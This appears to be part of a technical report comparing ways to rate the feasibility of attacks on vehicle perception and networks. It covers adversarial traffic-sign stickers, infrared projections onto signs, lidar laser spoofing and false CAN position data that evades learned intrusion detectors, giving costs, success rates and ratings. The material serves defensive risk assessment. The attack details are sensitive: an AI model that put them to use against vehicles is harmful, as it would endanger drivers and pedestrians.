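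People were harder to fool than the detectors. In a survey of 121 people, 21% judged a DiffSign pattern to be a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Many drivers would therefore not know why their car had reported a 5 km/h limit.

The tests on production cars checked only what the display showed, but the harm would come from what the car does next. In a simulator, DiffSign made the vehicle stop in all ten runs, while the older patterns never did, mainly because the simulated car detected them too late. Other research shows that a model's error can fail to change how the vehicle drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which attacks that made a model miss more than 70% of objects had no effect on the complete driving system. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried the patterns, and in several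 cases the model often reported a stop sign but the vehicle did not stop.

Hiding a sign with a published sticker is hard on most cars and easy on perhaps one, by the measure used in these comparisons. Making a car display a fake sign is easy for someone who already has a suitable poster, at least on the two brands that Ma and colleagues tested. Nobody in these studies made a production car brake dangerously, so the evidence does not show how difficult that is.

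### Rating the stickers by attack potential

The ratings below are original to this report, except for two by Kühr and colleagues. The first is for an attacker who needs up to six months (17 points), expert skills (6), public knowledge (0), an easy window of opportunity (1) and standard equipment (0). The total is 24 points, which means low attack feasibility. The evidence supports some of these levels better than others.

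- **Equipment:** Standard (0) fits. The attacker needs a printer and a computer with a graphics card. The data-centre card that Ma and colleagues used was faster than necessary for a single pattern. Projecting infrared light onto a sign is a separate attack path with its own equipment.
- **Window of opportunity:** Easy (1) is reasonable, because a sign stands beside a public road and attaching a sticker takes little time. For a fake sign on the attacker's own van, the window is unlimited (0), but the rating stays the same.
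- **Expertise:** Expert (6) fits somebody who develops a pattern. The difficulties at the Joint Research Centre rule out anything lower, at least for an attacker who starts from a paper.
- **Knowledge:** Public (0) holds only if a pattern made on an open model works on the target car. For fake signs, Ma and colleagues showed this on two brands. For hiding a sign on a particular car, 28 failures in 30 make it a poor assumption, and the attacker may need the carmaker's model, which is at least confidential (7).
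- **Elapsed time:** None of the studies reports how long development took. The 27 minutes cover only the generation of a pattern and leave out the invention of the method, so up to a month (4) and up to six months (17) both remain possible.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, pattern transfers, up to 6 months | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
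| First attacker, pattern transfers, up to 1 month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| First attacker, needs confidential model, up to 6 months | 17 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 31 | Very low |
| First attacker, needs confidential model, up to 1 month | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 18 | Medium |
| Follower with a working pattern | 0–1 | 0–3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1–5 | High |

The first attacker can thus receive any of the four ratings, depending on the two uncertain factors, time and knowledge. The two rows that require a confidential model understate the difficulty of the attack, because they include no extra time for obtaining the model. If only a few individuals at the carmaker have access to the model, the knowledge score rises to 11, which brings even the one-month attack to a sum of 22 and a low rating.

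The low rating in the first row is fragile for another reason. A sum of 24 is the highest that still counts as low, so one more point would change the rating to very low. An analyst who decides that the work needs specialists from more than one field would score expertise as 8, which raises the sum to 26. For an attack developed within a month, the same change raises the sum to 13, and the rating stays high.

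The follower's high rating assumes that the published pattern works. A follower can cheaply print the sticker and put it on a stop sign, but on most cars it will have no effect. An attack path has to end in harm, so for most cars the evidence doesn't support a high rating for a follower using the older stickers. The exception is the car model on which two attacks worked every time.

An attacker who has only a published paper, not a finished pattern, may still need an expert and several weeks, and should receive roughly the first attacker's score. The experience at the Joint Research Centre suggests this, as do two problems that Ma and colleagues had. They had no official source code for SIB and depended on patterns that its developers supplied. They also tried to rebuild another attack, FTE, and found that its paper left out key details.

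A follower is more plausible for fake signs, because a poster that works on two brands and several open detectors has a fair chance of working on other cars. Ma and colleagues concealed the brands, so a follower would not know in advance which cars respond, but could find out by driving past the poster. If a working poster circulates, the sum is at most 5 and feasibility is high. Breier and Hou explain that analysts rate elapsed time against expert knowledge at the time of rating, so a team that rated fake signs before November 2025 would have to revisit its result.

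Two of the older stickers, RP2 and SIB, have published ratings. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) used the attack-potential method in *SoK*, a review of attacks on vehicle cameras, and rated the feasibility of both as low. They left out elapsed time, replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which researchers had tested the attack, and gave every white-box attack 11 points for knowledge. RP2 scores 20 points, with 11 for knowledge, 8 for multiple experts and 1 for distance. SIB scores 21, including 6 for expertise and 4 for specialised equipment.

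Without the 11 points for knowledge, RP2 would score 9 and SIB 10, and both would be rated high. Those points are hard to justify for the experiments, where white-box access meant knowing the parameters of a research model that was not secret. For commercial cars, however, the low rating from Kühr and colleagues is more plausible than a high one, because an attacker who cannot rely on an attack transferring from another model might need the carmaker's own.

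An easier path to the same harm can also make the sticker's rating irrelevant. Anyone can cover a stop sign with a bag or black paint in minutes, an attack with a sum of 1. Breier and Hou propose a formal test for whether a simpler path makes it unnecessary to study a sophisticated one. For a driverless car that relies on seeing the sign, the bag probably makes the sticker unnecessary. In a car with an attentive driver, the two attacks differ because a covered sign is conspicuous and somebody will soon report it, while a sticker can leave the sign readable to people and mislead only the car.

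### Which vector is a traffic sign?

Both of the other methods require rating the attack vector. The CVSS definitions don't fit a sticker well, because a traffic sign is part of neither the vehicle nor a network. The same problem arises with light reflected onto a sign.

The Physical rating fits only if the analyst treats the sign, which the attacker has to touch, as part of the vehicle system. Everything a camera can see would then have to be part of that system too. The vulnerable component is the recognition model inside the car, and the attacker never touches the car and doesn't have to be nearby when it drives past the sign.

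**Local** probably fits the wording best. The sticker resembles a malicious file, since the attacker prepares it elsewhere and the car's software processes it during normal operation. But a local attack typically needs a login or a user who opens the file, and the sticker attack needs neither.

A rating of **Adjacent** reflects the attack's limited range, which was up to 30 m for the posters that Ma and colleagues tested. But the rating normally applies to attacks over a network connection, with the attacker or their device within range. This attack uses light reflected from paper, and only the poster has to be near the car.

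**Network** is the hardest rating to justify for a paper sticker, and its definition gives no real support for it. An attacker can download the pattern from anywhere in the world, but the pattern reaches the car as light. The rating would be reasonable if the attacker broke into an internet-connected advertising screen and displayed the pattern there, but that is a different attack path with an additional step.

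The next table shows how each choice affects the ratings. The values of E are for an attacker who needs no privileges, and they follow the convention for these comparisons that ordinary driving does not count as user interaction.

| Vector | Rating by attack vector | CVSS, low complexity | CVSS, high complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Very low | 0.91, very low | 0.52, very low |
| Local | Low | 2.52, medium | 1.44, low |
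| Adjacent | Medium | 2.84, medium | 1.62, low |
| Network | High | 3.89, high | 2.22, medium |

The same sticker can receive any of the four ratings under either method. Excluding the network reading still leaves very low, low and medium. If the harm is severe, the risk value is then 2, 3 or 4, depending only on how the analyst interprets a definition that was not written for signs. More research on the attack would not resolve this difference, but measuring the development time would settle much of the disagreement about attack potential.

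Kühr and colleagues avoid the question by using distance, but they rate remote attacks as harder, while the attack-vector method rates remote access as the easiest option. They give a remote attack 10 points for its window of opportunity because the attacker would first have to break into the vehicle's software to reach the images.

CVSS has one advantage here, its complexity metric. The hiding stickers fit high complexity because their success depends on the viewing angle and the car's recognition system. For the fake-sign posters, a 97% success rate on two brands supports low complexity, at least in daylight. Under the local or adjacent reading, CVSS therefore rates the feasibility of hiding a sign as low and of faking one as medium, which matches the order of difficulty on real cars. No other input to the three methods reflects the failures on commercial systems as directly. The attack-potential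 method reflects them only if the analyst concludes that the attacker needs more time or confidential knowledge.

That advantage disappears if the analyst chooses the physical vector, because both attacks then rate very low. It also depends on whether the analyst counts driving past the sign as user interaction. If so, the rating under the local vector falls to low for a fake sign and to very low (E = 1.05) for a hiding sticker.

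The methods' results differ most for a follower with a working fake-sign poster. For severe harm, attack potential gives a risk of 5. CVSS gives 4 if the attack vector is local or adjacent and 2 if it is physical.

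## Light projected onto signs and into lidar sensors

An attacker can also change what a car perceives by shining light onto an object in the camera's view or straight into a sensor. One recent attack projects infrared patterns onto traffic signs with equipment that costs less than $50. Another fires lasers at the lidar of a moving car, using a self-built tracking device and laboratory instruments that together cost about $13,700. Neither attack requires touching the car or using its network, so the pair is a good test of whether a rating method distinguishes cheap attacks from expensive ones.

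### Infrared patterns on traffic signs

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Carmakers often leave out the filter that would block it, because it adds cost and makes the camera worse at night. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit et al., NDSS, February 2026) describes an attack that exploits the missing filter. The attacker prints a pattern of small squares on transparent film and projects it onto a sign with an infrared torch. The sign looks normal to a driver, but in the camera image its colours change everywhere except where the squares block the light.

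The film costs about 10 cents per pattern. Computing a pattern takes about four minutes, and setting it up at the sign takes about 50 seconds. Infrared projectors could achieve the same effect for tens of thousands of dollars. Earlier attacks with infrared lasers cost thousands of dollars and could make a classifier give a wrong answer, but the attacker could not choose which one.

The researchers tested ten patterns for each intended error, first with a stationary camera and then from a car that approached the sign from 30 m away. The outdoor results were:

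| Intended error | Stationary, share of patterns | 10 km/h, share of images | 30 km/h, share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Higher speed limit | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

These rates are high, but those for the moving car are percentages of single images, not of drives past the sign. Many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they detect it, so hiding it in 85.7% of images is not enough. If the images were independent, the sign would stay hidden through ten of them only 21% of the time (0.857¹⁰). Making the car read a false speed limit is more promising for the attacker, as it was with printed posters.

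Distance made little difference within the range tested. With the camera 4 to 9 m from the sign, success was above 90% at most positions, although it fell to 50% at one steep angle. Headlights did not disrupt the attack, but ambient light matters much more than distance. The physical tests were done at about 1,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day. In simulation, the success rate for lowering a speed limit on German signs was 92% at 2,000 lux, 41% at 4,000 and under 5% at 5,000. Simulated success rates were somewhat lower than those with real infrared images, so the real decline may be less steep. Full daylight is usually above 10,000 lux, so the attack probably works only at dusk, at night or under heavy cloud.

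Nobody has shown the attack on a production car. Zimmer and colleagues used open models and two separate cameras, one of a type common in vehicle research, and reported the results to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi. Their main classifiers were GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, which earlier research had found unusually easy to fool, but three larger networks resisted the attack no better in simulation when the attacker could query them directly.

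The researchers also developed a defence in which a general-purpose segmentation model counts the separate shapes in the image of a sign, and the car treats the sign as manipulated if there are too many. On images from a stationary camera, this reached an F1-score of 99%, a measure that combines how many attacks a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct. The attack still succeeded about 2% of the time. From the moving car, the F1-score was 85% and a quarter of the manipulated images got through. The two settings also needed different thresholds, 22 shapes for the stationary camera and 9 for the moving car, so one fixed threshold would do worse in at least one of them.

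### Access to the classifier's scores

To compute a pattern, a program randomly rearranges the squares and keeps the changes that move the classifier towards the wrong answer. The program therefore needs the probability that the classifier assigns to each type of sign. Zimmer and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the target model and read these probabilities, for example through a debug interface, but does not know the model's parameters or training data.

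They also suggest that a car owner could watch how the dashboard responds to a manipulated sign. That is much weaker access, because a dashboard typically shows only the final answer, so the attacker would not learn whether a small change had helped. Each pattern for the physical tests was also allowed up to 2,500 queries, which at one minute per query could take more than 40 hours in front of the car.

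An attacker may not need the target model's scores if a pattern made on another model transfers. Patterns computed on one classifier fooled a different one in 56–77% of cases, and for object detectors the rate was about 93%. The researchers conclude that an attacker does not have to query the model in the victim's car, which is reasonable for hiding a sign or causing some error. The transfer tests on classifiers were simulations in dim light and counted any wrong answer as a success, so they do not show that a pattern can turn a 100 km/h sign into a 30 km/h sign on a model the attacker has never queried.

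### Lasers fired at a moving car

In lidar spoofing, an attacker fires laser pulses into the sensor to overwrite the weaker echoes of the sensor's own pulses, which can make objects appear or disappear. Earlier demonstrations reached vehicle speeds of at most 5 km/h and ranges of at most 15 m. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended these to 60 km/h and 110 m in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025).

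Range makes the attack difficult. At 100 m, a one-degree aiming error misses by about 1.7 m. The researchers therefore built a device in which an infrared camera finds the lidar by the light it emits, a precise motor keeps the device aimed at it, and two lasers cover a large enough area to hit it despite small aiming errors. An object detector trained to find the lidar in ordinary camera images failed even at 10 m.

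The device cost $2,300 in off-the-shelf parts. A signal generator, power supplies and a laptop added $11,400. The researchers think that, after some engineering work, a part costing a few hundred dollars could replace the $6,700 generator. That would lower the total to about $7,400, which is still roughly 150 times the cost of the infrared attack.

In tests of the device on a private road, a car with a commercial lidar on its roof drove past a pedestrian standing beside the lane, four times at each speed. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the manufacturer's own detector in 100% of the measurements from 70 m down to 30 m, and in 96% between 30 and 20 m. The detector therefore missed the pedestrian for about three seconds, until the car was within its braking distance. Without an attack, it found the pedestrian every time between 40 and 10 m. Higher speed did not reduce the attack's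 effect.

Some newer lidars vary the interval between paired pulses to recognise their own echoes, a feature called pulse fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues developed a stronger attack for these sensors. In a road test at 60 km/h, it succeeded in every measurement beyond 40 m, in 87% between 40 and 30 m and in 50% between 30 and 20 m. But at 20 to 30 m the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack. The road test therefore shows no effect on this sensor at that range, where an attack matters most, although the attack succeeded 98% of the time in a test with a parked car 12 m away.

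The researchers also attacked a small self-driving vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. It normally stopped 7 m before an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the inflatable at 5 km/h. In another run at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. This is stronger evidence of harm than the infrared study provides, but it did not test a learned model, because the vehicle detected obstacles with a fixed rule that grouped nearby laser points. A trained detector would also miss an object whose points had been removed.

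No commercial robotaxi was tested, and a complete product may resist the attack. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, lists conditions for a collision after an attack removes an object from the lidar data: the car must rely mainly on lidar when it combines sensor data, the object must be close, and the attack must continue with few interruptions. The attack device also relies on the road being straight and flat and the lidar being at a known height.

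*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that misleads a vehicle about its own position by disturbing how it matches successive lidar scans. The paper also shows that the vehicle's existing motion sensors can reveal the attack. Estimating position this way need not involve a trained model, so the attack falls outside evasion as defined here.

Some attacks on lidar are inexpensive. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirror-like surfaces to add objects to a lidar's view or remove them. They needed no laser of their own, and the attacks caused hazardous driving behaviour in Autoware.

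### Attack potential separates the two

The ratings in this table are original to this report. They apply to a target camera with no infrared filter and a sign in dim light.

| Attack and attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, follower, pattern transfers | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | High |
| Infrared, follower, needs scores, restricted information | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 | High |
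| Infrared, follower, needs scores, confidential information | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 16 | Medium |
| Infrared, first attacker, pattern transfers, up to 1 month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Infrared, first attacker, pattern transfers, up to 6 months | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| Lidar, follower | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 21 | Low |
| Lidar, first attacker | 17–19 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 36–38 | Very low |

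If the harm is severe, the risk value is 5 for a follower of the infrared attack whose pattern transfers and 3 for a follower of the lidar attack. This ranking matches how the two attacks compare on cost, equipment and skill. There is no success rate for either attack on a complete production car, so the evidence cannot confirm the exact levels.

The infrared follower's rating would not change under stricter assumptions. Zimmer and colleagues published their code, and the remaining work takes minutes. Even if an analyst classed the torch as specialised equipment and required an expert, the sum would be only 11.

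Access to the model's scores is harder to rate because the attack-potential method has no factor for it. An attacker with this access needs less knowledge of the model, since its parameters are no longer required, but must know how to open the debug interface. That could be restricted information shared with workshops or confidential information held by one supplier. Diagnostic tools also raise the equipment level. In the table, the difference between restricted and confidential information is enough to move the rating from high to medium.

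The window of opportunity hardly changes if attackers query their own car, because their access to it is unlimited. Access to the roadside sign then determines the level, which is worth 1 point. If an analyst assumes that attackers must get the model's scores from a stranger's parked car, the window becomes difficult, which adds 9 points. With restricted information, the sum rises from 12 to 21 and the rating falls from high to low. That assumption makes little sense when cars of the same type run the same model, but the method does not rule it out.

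The lidar follower's rating is less certain. Knowledge can stay at 0, because an attacker can identify the sensor from its appearance or from documents, as *SLAMSpoof* (2025) assumes for a roadside attack. Equipment could be specialised (4), because all the parts are on sale, or bespoke (7), because someone has to build the tracking device. Choosing specialised reduces the sum to 18 and raises the rating to medium. An easy window of opportunity or a building time of one week would each have the same effect. All three changes together reduce the sum to 12 and raise the rating to high, although an expert is unlikely to reproduce a system of this kind from a paper in a week. If building it takes more than a month, the sum is 34 and the rating is very low.

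The first lidar attacker likely needed up to six months or more. Nine researchers from two universities worked on the device, and preliminary papers appeared a year before the full results. Their work combined optics, electronics, motor control and machine learning, so an expertise rating of "multiple experts" (8) fits better than one for a single expert.

An attacker repeating the mirror attack who needs a week, some proficiency and an easy window of opportunity scores 5, which is a high feasibility rating. If mirrors can hide the same obstacle from the same car, the threat scenario takes that rating, and the laser's rating doesn't affect the final risk.

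### The vector cannot separate them, and CVSS barely can

In both attacks, light travels to the car from equipment beside the road. An analyst who applies the attack-vector method consistently will therefore give both attacks the same rating, whichever vector they choose for equipment outside the vehicle.

Assigning the two attacks inconsistent vectors is easy to defend, but it makes the ratings worse. The lidar attack resembles an adjacent attack because a transmitter near the car sends laser light into a receiver. The infrared pattern reaches the camera as part of an ordinary image, much like a malicious file, so it resembles a local attack. The method then rates the lidar attack medium and the cheap infrared attack low.

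Laser attacks get harder with distance, whereas the method assumes they get easier. The attacker needs the tracking camera and the precise motor because of the range, which also accounts for much of the expense.

Two of the three remaining CVSS inputs are the same for both attacks, since neither attacker needs privileges on the car at the time of the attack and ordinary driving does not count as user interaction. The third input, complexity, can be low or high. As with the stickers, a local or adjacent vector gives a medium rating if complexity is low and a low rating if it is high, while a physical vector gives a very low rating in either case.

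For the infrared attack, the obvious condition outside the attacker's control is daylight, although an attacker can wait for the evening. For the lidar attack, it is whether the sensor has effective pulse fingerprinting. The ratings under a local or adjacent vector are therefore:

| Conditions | Infrared | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, lidar without fingerprinting | Low | Medium |
| After dark, lidar without fingerprinting | Medium | Medium |
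| Daylight, lidar with fingerprinting | Low | Low |
| After dark, lidar with fingerprinting | Medium | Low |

CVSS ranks the two attacks by cost in only one of the four cases, and there the reason is the sensor's design, not the attacker's expense. Still, the CVSS complexity metric reflects a difference that attack potential does not. The lidar follower's attack potential sum is 21 with or without fingerprinting, even though fingerprinting clearly affects how well the attack works.

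The methods disagree more when an infrared attacker needs scores. Getting them means plugging into a debug interface, which requires physical access, and the step that needs the closest access sets the vector for the whole attack path. The attack-vector method and CVSS therefore both rate the attack's feasibility very low, while the attack-potential method rates it high if the necessary information is no more than restricted. For severe harm, the risk value is 2 under the first two methods and 5 under the third. The lower value comes entirely from the need for physical access, which is hardly an obstacle because attackers can plug into their own car.

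### Ghosh's ratings of attacks on a vehicle camera

Published ratings of sensor attacks show that it is easy to get the arithmetic wrong. *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Ghosh, 2024), a doctoral dissertation sponsored by Ford, applied the attack-potential method to a camera and the model that classifies its images. The last column here applies the Annex G bands, which the dissertation also gives.

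| Attack path | Points for time, expertise, knowledge, window, equipment | Sum | Ghosh's rating | Rating by the bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on the lens | 0, 0, 0, 4, 0 | 4 | High | High |
| Remote "auto-control" attack | 1, 6, 0, 4, 4 | 15 | High | Medium |
| Remote lens flare or ghost image | 17, 6, 0, 4, 7 | 34 | Medium | Very low |
| Physical access to the car's network or control unit | 4, 6, 3, 10, 4 | 27 | Very low | Very low |
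| Malware | 4, 6, 3, 1, 4 | 18 | Medium | Medium |

Two of the five ratings do not match their sums. The error in the auto-control rating does not affect the risk, because the sticker on the lens is an easier attack in the same threat scenario. The lens flare error does affect it, because the attack is rated medium but its sum corresponds to very low. Ghosh calculates risk as R = 1 + I × F, where I is 2 for severe impact and F is 1.5 for medium feasibility and 0 for very low, so the published risk of 4 should be 1. Ghosh presents the values as examples for comparing methods, so they are weak evidence of how difficult any attack really is.

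The lens flare points are still useful for comparison because they match those of the lidar follower in every factor except time. Ghosh allows up to six months, compared with one month in the lidar rating, which accounts for the full 13-point difference between their totals of 34 and 21.

Ghosh also found that the standard's procedure tends to miss attacks of this kind before the rating step, because it starts from assets in the vehicle. Ghosh's asset list contains the camera, its images, the computer and the software, but no traffic signs. Ghosh therefore ran a second analysis with STPA-Sec, a method that starts from unacceptable losses and looks for unsafe interactions between a system and its surroundings. In that analysis, Ghosh listed projections onto an object and onto the camera lens as possible causes. STPA-Sec has no feasibility rating, so Ghosh combined it with the attack-potential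 method and added a factor for the robustness of the AI model.

*TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) says this combined approach addresses threats specific to perception, but objects that it complicates the risk calculation. The paper also criticises existing assessments for relying heavily on expert judgement without stating how confident the experts are. A robustness factor adds another such judgement unless the analyst has test results for the model in the car. The infrared and lidar studies provide no such results for a complete production system.

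## False sensor data that learned intrusion detectors miss

An attacker inside a car's internal network can change a measurement after it leaves the sensor, without having to fool a camera or lidar. Carmakers can use learned intrusion detectors to catch such changes. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) describes an attack that moved a simulated car out of its lane while five learned detectors raised few alarms. The paper also gives attack-potential points for every attack it tests, so its ratings can be checked.

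### The lane-keeping system and its detectors

The item under assessment is the function that keeps a car in its lane. The steering controller receives the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading and its yaw rate (how fast it is turning). A Kalman filter, a standard estimation algorithm, predicts each measurement, compares the prediction with the received value and combines the two into an estimate of the car's position, which the controller uses to steer.

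The measurements travel over the Controller Area Network (CAN), which links a car's control units and has no built-in way to verify who sent a message. The attacker sits between the position sensor and the controller. They replace only the distance from the lane centre and read the other values without changing them.

The five detectors (CANet, INDRA, NeuroCAN, DL-LSTM and DL-CNNLSTM) are neural networks trained to reconstruct normal messages. They raise an alarm when a message differs too much from its reconstruction. Each one processes all three signals together, so a false position that doesn't fit the heading or the yaw rate should stand out. The researchers added two monitors that use no machine learning. One measures how much the data differ from the Kalman filter's predictions, and the other raises an alarm when messages stop arriving.

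This attack is a strict form of black-box evasion, since the attacker knows nothing about the detectors and never queries them. It works because the false values resemble normal driving. The attacker records ordinary network traffic to learn how the position signal usually changes. The false signal follows that pattern with a small error that grows gradually, so no single message looks unusual. The Kalman filter includes the error in its estimate, and the controller corrects for an offset that does not exist, steering the car out of its lane while the reported position stays inside it.

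### Results and limits of the simulation

The researchers tested the attack during a single lane change, a manoeuvre missing from both the attacker's recordings and the detectors' training data. During the 9.6-second attack, the car strayed up to 1.25 m from its intended path, crossing the lane edge 0.9 m away, and spent 9.21 seconds outside the lane. The paper's results table gives 1.27 m and 9.22 seconds instead.

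No monitor raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of samples. Four conventional attacks also took the car out of its lane, but the most sensitive monitor for each raised alarms on 66% to 100% of samples. The 100% was for an attack that withheld the position measurement. All five learned detectors missed it completely because they had no data to reconstruct, but the monitor for missing messages caught it at once.

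The evidence comes from one simulated vehicle, with results averaged over three runs with different random noise. The vehicle weighed 380 kg and drove at 20 km/h in a lane 1.8 m wide. That is much narrower than an ordinary traffic lane, but an error of 1.25 m would still put a car of normal width over the line on most roads. The attack assumes that driving conditions match those in the recording. The simulated vehicle had no second position measurement that could contradict the false one.

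Despite the low alarm rates, a system that counted alarms over several seconds might detect the attack. The researchers set every monitor to give false alarms on 1% of normal samples. With a measurement every millisecond, that is ten false alarms a second, far too many for a car to act on each one. Over the whole attack, a detector would raise about 96 alarms at the normal rate and about 230 at 2.4%. This difference does not prove that counting would work, because alarms can cluster and an unfamiliar manoeuvre may cause more of them even without an attack.

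### Two published ratings for the same effect

For comparison, ud din and Ahmed also tested an attacker who has the car's design data, including the equations for its motion and the settings of its Kalman filter. They call this attack model-based, and the attack that uses only recordings model-free. Here "model" means a mathematical description of the vehicle, not a neural network. Their ratings are:

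| Factor | Model-free attack | Model-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 week, 1 | up to 1 month, 4 |
| Expertise | proficient, 3 | expert, 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | public, 0 | confidential, 7 |
| Window of opportunity | moderate, 4 | moderate, 4 |
| Equipment | standard, 0 | standard, 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 21 |
| Attack feasibility | High | Low |

The window of opportunity is moderate because the attacker has to record normal traffic and then keep the ability to change one signal. The equipment needed is a laptop and a network interface.

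The two attacks had practically the same effect. The model-based attack also moved the car 1.25 m and kept it outside the lane for 9.20 seconds, with a highest alarm rate of 2.2%. The design data barely helped the attacker, but using them adds 13 points and lowers the attack feasibility rating by two levels.

The 21 points accurately reflect what the model-based attack uses, but they overstate how well the car resists false position data, because an attacker can get the same result with less. If an analyst lists both attacks as paths to the same threat scenario, the easier one sets the feasibility rating and the 21 points have no effect on the risk. An analyst who knew only of model-based attacks would rate feasibility low and, for severe harm, the risk at 3. Adding the model-free attack raises the risk to 5.

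The 8 points also fit an attacker who reuses the published method better than one who has to develop it. ud din and Ahmed justify the one-week limit by saying that fitting a statistical model to recorded data is simple, but this leaves out the time they needed to invent and test the method. Reuse is realistic because they have published their code. An attacker who had to develop the method would probably need to be an expert (6 points). With the other levels unchanged, the sum is 14 (medium) if development took up to a month and 27 (very low) if it took up to six months. These two ratings are this report's own.

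The rating also assumes public knowledge of which bits of a message contain the car's position, which ud din and Ahmed expect the attacker to find in public specifications or shared databases of decoded signals. For a car that no such database covers, the attacker may have to decode the signals themselves or obtain the carmaker's list. If that list is confidential, the model-free sum rises to 15 and the rating falls to medium.

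The two attacks get the same rating under CVSS. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* tells analysts to assume that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target's weaknesses, and it excludes detailed knowledge of the component from the complexity metric.

### The way into the network

Both published sums are for an attacker who is already inside the network. A complete attack path must also include the entry step, and two documented cases show roughly what that step requires.

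Thieves have broken into the network of the 2021 Toyota RAV4 from outside the car. They reached it through a headlight connector and sent forged messages that let them drive away, according to *CVE-2023-29389* (2023), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database that dates one case to July 2022. The thieves only had to add messages, whereas the lane-keeping attacker has to replace genuine ones and leave a device in the car that works while somebody else is driving.

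The other case is a remote attack. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that PCAutomotive, a security testing company, got into a 2020 Nissan Leaf's internal network through the infotainment system's Bluetooth connection, then set up a control channel over the mobile network. The researchers could control the steering. They needed only readily available tools but an expert understanding of the car's software, according to newmobility.news' *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering* (2025). The attack also took considerable work, involving a chain of 11 vulnerabilities and a test bench that the team built from salvaged parts, according to CyberInsider's *Nissan Leaf Remotely Hacked via Bluetooth and DNS Attack*.

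The next table gives original ratings for complete paths that end in the model-free attack. The ratings combine the steps as in the earlier cases, adding up only the durations. Each assumes an attacker who repeats the published manipulation with specialised equipment, either a device fitted into the wiring or a test bench.

| Entry into the network | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Rating |
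|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tap on the wiring, moderate window | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | High |
| Known tap on the wiring, difficult window | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 18 | Medium |
| Packaged Bluetooth attack | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | High |
| New Bluetooth attack, up to 1 month in total | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 | Medium |
| New Bluetooth attack, up to 6 months in total | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 31 | Very low |

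The entry step adds between 4 and 23 points to the published sum of 8. For a new remote attack, finding the way in therefore takes most of the effort, and evading the detectors adds little. Evasion can still matter when it pushes the total time into the next level. If finding the way in takes four weeks and preparing the false data takes another week, the total exceeds a month and the sum rises from 18 to 31.

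The result for the tap depends on the window of opportunity. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) splits this factor into the kind of access an attacker needs and how long the target is exposed. Under this scheme, if someone must partly dismantle the car to reach a network cable that is always active, the window is medium, which corresponds to 4 points. On Breier and Hou's reading, the window is difficult and scores 10.

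Evaluators in other industries have not settled how to rate an attack with several parts. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, notes in slides comparing the general IT scale with the smart card scale that multi-part attacks are "not really considered". ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices*, guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds the points for identifying an attack to those for exploiting it, because both belong to the complete attack. If entry takes a day, adding entry and manipulation in the same way would give the tap with a difficult window 17 + 8 = 25 points and lower its feasibility rating from medium to very low.

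### Ratings by vector and by CVSS

The attack-vector method and CVSS depend heavily on the entry step. Their ratings are also original to this report, and they are the same for the model-free and model-based attacks. The Bluetooth row includes user interaction because TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* reports that the Leaf attack needed it. The other rows assume no user interaction, and no row requires privileges.

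| Entry into the network | Rating by attack vector | CVSS, low complexity | CVSS, high complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap on the wiring (physical) | Very low | 0.91, very low | 0.52, very low |
| Bluetooth (adjacent) | Medium | 2.07, medium | 1.18, low |
| Internet or mobile connection (network) | High | 3.89, high | 2.22, medium |

High complexity fits the attack better because the lane-keeping attacker has to get between two communicating parties, which FIRST lists as an example of high complexity. With that rating, the risk for severe harm is 2 for the tap, 3 for Bluetooth and 4 for the internet connection.

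The attack potential method gives nearly the opposite order when the attacker has to find their own remote entry. The tap scores 12 or 18, and the new Bluetooth attack scores 18 or 31. Two suppliers who used different methods would disagree about whether to protect the wiring or the wireless connection first, as they would with the power window.

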